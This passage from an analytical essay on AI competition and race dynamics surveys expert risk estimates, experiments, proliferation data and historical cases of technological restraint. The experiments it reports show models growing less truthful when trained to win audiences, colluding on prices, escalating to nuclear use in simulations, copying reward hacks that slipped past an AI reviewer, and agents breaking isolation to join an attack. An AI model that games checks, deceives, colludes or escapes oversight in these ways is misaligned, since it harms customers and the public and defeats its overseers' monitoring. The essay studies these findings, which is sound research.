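Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity of all 24 risks. If the annual risk were constant, the 16.6 percent risk over five years under business as usual would be about 3.6 percent a year, and the 7 percent risk with mitigations would be about 1.5 percent a year. The chance of getting through twenty years without such a catastrophe would then be 48 percent under business as usual and 75 percent with mitigations. But the experts gave no estimates beyond 2030, and the risk could change greatly as AI improves.

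The survey also counts events as catastrophes that are far smaller than the disasters in most arguments about AI races. A loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, is enough. The forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite for comparison used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, and estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

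The percentages for different risks should not be added together, because the risks can overlap. If a company releases a dangerous system because it fears a rival, the resulting disaster could count under both competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities. One expert raised their ratings after reading other people's comments, reasoning that many severe harms begin with pressure to cut corners.

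Experts estimate that mitigations would reduce the risk from competition by more than half. This might mean they consider racing easier to control than, for example, the concentration of power. But the survey did not specify the mitigations. Some experts may have imagined a common rule for all developers and others only better safety tests, so the estimates do not show which measure would work.

### Where the experts disagree

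The written comments show more of the disagreement than the averages do. One expert thought companies could calm a race with only "a little bit of coordination". The expert suggested that AI developers could jointly own an insurance company, use it to set minimum standards, police one another and share safety research. They would have a selfish reason to do this, because a serious accident at one company could bring public anger and strict regulation for all. The expert was less certain that countries could cooperate.

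Another expert expected companies to release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was likely, as car and chemical companies have done with their products. This expert thought the pressure to do so would be stronger in AI because the winner may take everything. The two experts disagree mainly about what competitors fear most. An insurer that polices its members could succeed if each company worries more about an accident that damages the whole industry than about coming second. Otherwise, members would have reason to cheat or leave.

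Experts also imagined different futures with multiple AI systems. One expected many systems with narrow goals, such as increasing profit or managing a power grid, rather than a single superintelligence. This expert therefore gave more weight to repeated, moderate harm and less to complete success or catastrophe. Another feared that millions of interacting AI agents would behave in ways nobody had intended, and that society would depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

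### Whose opinions the survey measures

Surveys like this measure what a particular group of people believe, not how often an event happens. The answers are evidence that many specialists take races seriously, and participants explain why in their comments. But experts on a risk may both know more and worry more about it than other people. Those who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics rated it as highly as any other risk, but when all participants could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, it was not among the five most common choices.

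About 79 percent of the survey respondents who gave a region came from Europe or North America, and only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company. The organisers chose participants for their knowledge of AI risks rather than for accurate past predictions. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. The survey is also not fully independent of the other evidence on races, because Han co-authored it. Many of the co-authors took part as experts.

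Experts in the survey gave power centralization, in which owners of powerful AI gain wealth and influence at other people's expense, an 18.0 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, compared with 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics. The uncertainty ranges, 12 to 25 percent and 12 to 22 percent, overlap almost completely. The question about power centralization was the closest the survey came to asking whether one dominant AI power would be safer than several. Power centralization and competitive dynamics can also occur together, since three companies could compete fiercely and still dominate everyone else.

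To address the choice directly, survey researchers would have to ask each expert to estimate the chance of catastrophe if one power gains control of advanced AI, and the chance if several powers stay roughly level. They would also have to specify who the single power is and how it won, because an expert might trust an international project that all the major states had agreed to join far more than a company that had defeated its rivals.

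## What happens when AI systems compete or copy one another

Experimenters have more control over AI systems than over people. They can run thousands of copies of one model, reset a copy to an earlier point and change a single sentence in its input. Their experiments mainly test the fourth step of the argument for instability, in which competition decides which systems spread, and the fifth, in which nobody inside the competition can stop it.

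### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether models become less honest when developers train them to win customers, votes or attention. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. The instructions told both models to stay truthful. The experiment had four stages:

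1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story.
2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the first model to write more like the message that most of the audience preferred, and to predict the audience's comments.
4. The trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages of both for false or harmful content.

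| Setting | Model | Contests the trained version won | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

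The false claims were often small. In a pitch for a watch case, a trained model said the case was silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80. After training, the share of campaign statements that were populist also rose, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama, and both models wrote slightly more posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. El and Zou also showed real people 925 pairs of sales pitches. These people preferred the trained Llama's version 56 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did.

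These results support the fourth step, but the link between winning and lying is weak. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products 40 percent more often after training but won hardly any more customers. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou's abstract makes the link look stronger than it is, because it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in election disinformation.

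The experiment also does not isolate the effect of competition. A monopolist has reason to train a persuasive model too, and the training might make that model equally dishonest. To find out whether competition makes models more dishonest, experimenters would have to compare models trained with no competitors, one competitor and several.

### Sellers that settle on high prices

Rivals can also harm the public by competing too little. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models each set prices for an imaginary firm over 300 periods. Each model could see both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor also being a machine. The models could not message each other.

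The study's demand formula makes this a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If each unit costs 1 to make, the firms earn the following profits per period:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

A firm that undercuts its rival gains about 7 in that period. But if the rival responds with a permanent price war, the firm that undercut loses about 11 in every later period. Two patient firms can therefore keep prices high without making an agreement. Their customers pay 31 percent more than under competition and buy 23 percent less.

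The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, the firms earned almost as much as a monopolist who owned both. When the instructions added that lower prices usually increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A regulator would struggle to write rules for such instructions, because neither set appears to encourage collusion.

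The models' written plans may explain why prices stayed high. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, but most of those expressed a wish to avoid one. To test whether such statements affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of the completed runs about 3,000 times, each time replacing a model's plan with one sentence about avoiding a price war. The models then set substantially higher prices. The main experiment used GPT-4, but the researchers later found similar behaviour with GPT-5.2.

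*Institutional AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which simpler learning programs also reached high prices without communicating. In others, language models running firms that sold several goods divided the markets between them.

Such pricing is a counterexample to a broad reading of the fifth step, because rivals stopped competing even though no one enforced a common rule. The threat of lasting retaliation restrained them, and it also sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But restraint is harder to sustain in a larger group. With five firms and the same demand formula, a firm that undercut the monopoly price would double its profit for one period, from 17 to 34, and a price war would have to last two periods instead of one to cancel the gain.

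### Evidence from German petrol stations

Real markets show a similar pattern with older software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations had adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in stations' pricing patterns. Stations that choose new software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. To reduce this problem, they relied on decisions at each brand's headquarters, which depend less on any one station's circumstances.

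In the working-paper version, Assad reports that adopting the software raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by 9 percent at stations with local competitors. There was no such increase at stations without competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but they rose by 28 percent if both did. For a station with a margin of 8 cents per litre, that would be an increase of about 2 cents.

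If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. They did not, which suggests that the software weakened competition, although the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it and could not observe how it set prices. The harm was modest and reversible, unlike the catastrophes in most arguments about AI races.

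### Cooperation in repeated games

AI systems can also cooperate in games where cooperation doesn't come at customers' expense. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites Brookins and DeBacker's finding that GPT-3.5 reproduced human tendencies towards cooperation and fairness in simple games.

Whether cooperation lasts depends on the other players. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises a 2025 tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which models from three companies made nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was disastrous for them against hostile opponents. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative players and retaliated against uncooperative ones. Anthropic's Claude adjusted its strategy more flexibly.

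The tournament supports the fourth step in one respect, because a model that cooperates unconditionally can lose to one that exploits it. But if every model had been cooperative, none would have been exploited. So if one developer trains a ruthless model, other developers' models could be worse off for cooperating.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne also tested how models behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers, which bears on whether such powers would hold one another in check. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

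Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice after accidents made its already extreme choices worse. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance.

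Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of its six appearances without a deadline, but in all eight with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted from this earlier restraint that GPT-5.2 would hold back. The attack resembles Fearon's commitment problem, in which a state that expects to lose later has reason to fight now. It also suggests that a rival's past restraint may be poor evidence of what it will do at its last opportunity.

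The percentages are not estimates of how AI would behave in a real crisis. Each model appeared only 14 times, so one appearance accounts for about 7 percentage points. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other scenario details. Every game also had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat nuclear war as something to win rather than avoid.

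Earlier studies also found aggressive behaviour. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions justified a full nuclear attack by saying "I just want to have peace in the world." Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than human security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the crisis. Payne's games were all in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* points out, so the choice of language might also affect the results.

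### How cheating spreads through a team

Harmful behaviour can spread between AI systems even when they are not competing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this with reward hacking, which means passing an automated check without doing the task properly. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent was a model that could read and write files, run programs and submit its work.

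Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the error. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each one.

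| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments with slightly different conditions, all on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It seldom cheated alone and nearly always cheated after seeing a cheat succeed. The last row is especially troubling for efforts to control cheating by detecting it, because the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

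Vaid offers two explanations. A successful cheat may signal that the team permits cheating, and it also shows agents how to do it. The evidence supports both. Among agents with nothing to copy, a single sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the tests raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

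As with many builders, the chance that at least one agent cheats grows with the number of agents in a team. If each agent independently has a 7 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 25 percent in a team of four and 69 percent in a team of 16. But in a team, once one agent cheats, others also become more likely to cheat.

Cheating carried over to new work, but only while an agent could remember the earlier task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, also compared with 32 percent. Starting a new agent may therefore stop some of the spread.

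Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to always cheat, and 64 were always honest. The system did not mark any work as accepted. On one programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents copied the cheat. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends on the task, and two problems are too few to show how often it would.

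### Warnings that work if they come early

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up. In the networks, cheating reached 12 percent instead of 30 percent when they warned the others that the test was faulty. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat. In that case, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent if it had not.

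This result qualifies the fifth step. Participants can sometimes stop harmful behaviour without any power over the others, but they need to act before it brings any benefit. Vaid's agents were also teammates with nothing to lose by being honest, whereas a company that received a similar warning from a competitor might suspect a trick to slow it down.

Agents have also cooperated when nobody intended them to. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

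### Differences between developers

Leading AI models cheat at very different rates, which suggests that competition does not force every developer to accept the same bad habits. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheated in 25 test scenarios. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

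New models from two of the strongest competitors have the lowest rates, so this kind of honesty does not seem to be a serious commercial handicap. It may even be an advantage, since customers who pay for working software do not want software that only passes its tests. This is the best evidence for the view that developers and buyers can breed harmful traits out of AI systems. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for traits that harm only outsiders, such as a willingness to mislead voters on a customer's behalf.

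Some developers' models may cheat more than others because developers train them differently. According to a Gray Swan report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a model can learn to cheat if its training rewards it for passing a check, whether or not it did the task. A separate study, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models trained more aggressively to reason took such shortcuts more reliably. A developer in a hurry might therefore produce a model that cheats more, but none of these comparisons measured how much pressure each developer was under.

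Even low cheating rates lead to a lot of cheating when agents do a lot of work. With 100 independent opportunities, a model that cheats 0.8 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once, and one that cheats 4.1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance. Gray Swan therefore recommends a rate very close to zero.

Results also vary between tests, so a customer who chose a model for its honesty in one test could find that it cheats in another. Every frontier model tried to cheat, unprompted, in hacking exercises run by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because the institute's automated monitor could miss cases. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. But Vaid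 also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### From a few agents to a whole economy

A national economy has millions of participants who can change the rules as they go. In the experiments, no dishonest seller lost its reputation, no new firm entered to undercut high prices and no government stepped in. Over several years, such responses might correct much of the harm. But the experiments also leave out ways the harm could grow. El and Zou trained their models once, whereas a real company would retrain repeatedly on what sold best. Vaid's networks ran for five rounds, too few to show whether cheating would level off, die out or reach everyone.

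A short experiment cannot measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. If a market of AI systems had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, a hundred one-day simulations would probably all look stable. Researchers could run longer simulations, but they would have to decide in advance how customers, courts and governments react, and those decisions might largely determine the result.

Financial markets offer some larger-scale experience, because simple programs have traded with one another there for years. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. According to the official investigation, a fund company had used a program to sell a very large number of futures contracts, whose value depends on share prices. The program sold faster when trading was busier, whatever the price. Other programs bought the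 contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which made trading busier still. Automated trading may not have been the only cause, since prosecutors later charged a trader whose fake orders they said had contributed.

This could happen without any program malfunctioning or aiming at a crash, much as Critch's production web could arise without a hostile company. But the fall in futures prices stopped after the exchange automatically suspended trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. This shared rule worked because everyone trading those contracts had to use the same exchange, which could stop them all at once.

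## What the record of spread and restraint shows

Nobody can suspend AI development the way the exchange suspended trading. Its course depends on how many companies can build the most capable models and how soon others can copy them.

There are between four and about ten frontier developers, depending on how close to the best score a company has to be. That is far fewer than the 72 research programmes in the 2020 survey. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had models within about 4 points of the best score, and three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, were within 10 points. For comparison, OpenAI gained about 8 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models,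 whose weights stay private.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models trail closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for each major model from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score to the day its weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

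An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it is released, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. Epoch AI avoids understating the lag by averaging it over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate for 2023 to 2025. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, the average lag is six months.

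Both methods may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Epoch AI's average lag has grown slightly.

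The estimated lag is a little longer for hacking skills. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking to a model released four months earlier, and similar overall to one released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3. That model could also write working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Open models help defenders too. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used a GLM model during a cyberattack after closed models had refused to help.

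People who have a model's weights also need enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that it needs at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or 64 or more in the configuration that Mozilla lists. On one widely used index, the best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the best closed model, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below it. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer were a year or less behind the frontier. A capability therefore reaches companies and governments within about half a year, and hobbyists some months later.

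### Expensive chips and cheap imitation

Chips do more than any other factor to concentrate AI development. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it cost $6.4 billion and has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI used satellite images of the cooling equipment to calculate how much heat it could remove, and inferred the site's electrical power from that. It then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales.

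Huawei cannot easily catch up, because it lacks advanced memory. The total computing power of the chips it makes in 2026 will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

All this has given the United States a surprisingly short lead. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports on a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. Yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and the study projects that this rented capacity will grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

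Followers can also train models much more cheaply than leaders. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 1 percent of the computation that xAI had used for Grok 4 half a year earlier, and Kimi scored slightly higher. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Kimi would have needed only about a tenth as much computation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* relays a report that training Kimi K2 cost about $4.6 million, roughly what the computing for GPT-3 had cost five years before. That is so little that it probably leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

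One reason for the low cost is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The Institute for Progress considers it a main cause of China's progress, while China rejects the American accusation that its developers do this maliciously. If distillation matters as much as the institute thinks, followers are fast partly because they can train on the leaders' outputs, and a slowdown by the few leaders would slow the rest too. A veto by a few governments would then be more useful than one would expect from the number of builders alone.

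### A release with something missing

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows both spread and restraint. The company published the weights, which nobody can now recall, but first removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises used to train the model by trial and error. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

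Moonshot therefore left a viable design unpublished despite fierce competition, since it had the more capable version and could have released it. But the restraint was modest. The released model still beats its predecessor at hacking, and anyone with suitable data and hardware can train some of the missing skill back in. Moonshot also gave up little commercially, because it kept the general coding skills that most customers want. And its only limit was not to exceed what other models could already do, so its standard will loosen whenever a competitor advances.

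Other developers have become less open for commercial reasons. Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models but kept its newer Muse Spark closed, and Moonshot itself imposed stricter licence terms on Kimi K3 than on K2. @IT, summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that companies now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that the reasons for the delay have shifted from safety checks to business.

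### American buyers of Chinese models

Demand for these models is strong even in the United States, the country with the most to lose from their spread. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb used Alibaba models in customer support, DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere had built the main model of its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model.

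The companies had ordinary commercial reasons. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Companies can also adapt open weights to their own data. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models, and in August 2026, 60 percent of its American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The true share may be higher, because OpenRouter has no record of models that companies run on their own machines.

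Committee chairs Garbarino and Moolenaar want the government to bar Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Political pressure can influence buyers, since Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. But Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the chairs also recommend a national programme to develop American open-weight models. If the programme succeeded, American companies would depend less on China, but everyone else, including China, could download another strong model.

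### Nuclear weapons

The best-known failed forecast of proliferation was about nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

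Forecasts like Kennedy's were roughly counts of the countries with enough industry to build a bomb. That number grew, and in 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 countries or more had the know-how. But most of them did not want a bomb enough to accept the consequences. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and Sweden gave up a research programme that had run for years. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to abandon their programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added inspections, which work reasonably well because enriching uranium or producing plutonium requires large, recognisable plants.

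The number of countries able to build a nuclear bomb (*n*) rose, while the chance that any one of them would build it (*p*) fell. Alliances and inspections made the bomb less worth having, so for many countries it was no longer a viable option. This is good evidence against the idea that whoever can build a dangerous technology will.

The states that did build nuclear weapons showed much less restraint in what they built, and a few powerful rivals were enough to bring about the more destructive hydrogen bomb. In 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to develop it. President Truman ordered work to proceed anyway, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design in 1955.

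### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are cheaper and much easier to hide. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling. The convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

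The Soviet case is the strongest evidence for the second step, because a state secretly built weapons of doubtful military value that it had publicly given up. Defectors later said that Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Most other countries seem to have complied with the treaty, but their compliance did not protect the people of Sverdlovsk. Small groups have struggled to make such weapons. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo but harmed nobody, because it had used a vaccine strain.

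### Technologies that people resisted

The research group AI Impacts has collected cases of "resisted technological temptations", in which people had strong incentives to develop a technology but held back. *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (Grace, 2022), by a co-founder of the group, lists examples including human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, nuclear energy and geoengineering.

Human cloning has been a realistic prospect since 1996, when scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys about twenty years later. There is still no confirmed human clone. Dozens of countries ban it, although no binding world treaty does. But the temptation was never great, because few people want a clone badly enough to accept the many miscarriages and deaths that early human trials would probably have caused. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts.

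Editing the genes of embryos is a better test, because parents might pay a lot to spare a child a disease, and a country might hope to gain from a healthier population. Scientists mostly held back until 2018, when He Jiankui, a researcher in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. One person was enough to break the restraint, as the unilateralist's curse implies. But a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a collaborator to two, and no wave of imitators followed. Punishment can still protect a rule after the first violation, as long as that violation is survivable.

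Using sulphate particles to cool the planet, Bostrom's example of the curse, is also a real proposal. Smith and Wagner (2018) estimated that a programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year at first. Many governments could afford that, but none has started one. A small American company, Make Sunsets, released a few balloons in Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government soon announced a ban. But a government that acted alone would pay the whole cost and take all the blame while getting only a fraction of the benefit, because nobody can easily charge for a cooler planet.

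Grace's most striking example is vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million people a year. American regulators prohibited human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, and no other country developed a successful one. A single influential regulator can apparently hold back a whole field when companies need its market, even if the restriction does more harm than good.

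### Cost, visibility and profit

The table compares these technologies with two parts of AI development, since training a frontier model and adapting published weights are very different tasks.

| Technology | Cost to the builder | Visibility | Gain to the builder | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Billions of dollars | High | Great military power, no profit | Ten states built them, nine have them |
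| Biological weapons | Moderate | Low | Doubtful military value | Large secret programme despite a ban |
| Human cloning | Modest | Low until a birth | Small | No confirmed case |
| Edited embryos | Modest | Low until a birth | Possibly large | A few children, two researchers jailed |
| Cooling the planet | Billions of dollars a year | High | Shared by everyone | Tiny releases only |
| Training frontier AI | Billions of dollars for data centres | High | Very large profit and power | Four to ten developers |
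| Adapting open-weight AI | Low to moderate | Very low | Large | Widespread |

The record best supports the claim that when a technology offers a large profit or a decisive military advantage, some capable actor usually builds it, though others may refrain and the delay can be long. It does not support the strong form of the second step, that someone builds everything possible. The weaker form, that someone builds everything profitable or powerful enough to be worth it, fits the record much better but is still an exaggeration, because people held back embryo editing and the streptococcus vaccine for decades even though both had real value.

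The weak form risks circular reasoning, because a defender can always reply that a technology nobody built must not have been worth building. A fair test would have to judge whether a technology was worth building before knowing whether anyone built it. By that test, nuclear weapons would be worth building for a great power but not for Sweden, because American protection reduced the need for them and having them could have made Sweden a target. Restraint lasted longest where somebody had made the technology less rewarding.

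By this standard, AI is a hard case. Training a frontier model resembles a nuclear programme because it needs enormous facilities that satellites can detect. Once a developer publishes the weights, the later stages are more like biological weapons work, which a small team can do unseen. Unlike either kind of weapon, AI also earns money at every stage, so a government that gave it up would lose tax revenue and take away products that customers want.

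### What is missing from the record

No company sells abandoned technologies and few historians write about them, so the known cases of restraint are probably a small part of the total. This makes the second step look stronger than it is. Secret programmes have the opposite effect, because they hide failures of restraint. A historian in 1985 who didn't know about the secret Soviet programme might well have counted biological weapons as a success for restraint.

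There are also too few cases to estimate a rate of restraint. If people had resisted three of six comparable technologies, and the six were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 12 and 88 percent. Researchers chose the cases here because they were interesting, not at random, and several are related. Human cloning and embryo editing, for example, faced the same moral objections and much the same laws.

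Restraint can end even after it has long seemed permanent. In the early 1960s the United States tested an engine for a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The missile could have flown for a very long time, leaving a trail of radiation. The United States cancelled the project in 1964, partly because ballistic missiles did the job better. For decades the missile was a good example of a weapon that could be built but that nobody wanted. In October 2025 Russia announced that it had flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile for 14,000 kilometres.

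## What companies and governments have done under competitive pressure

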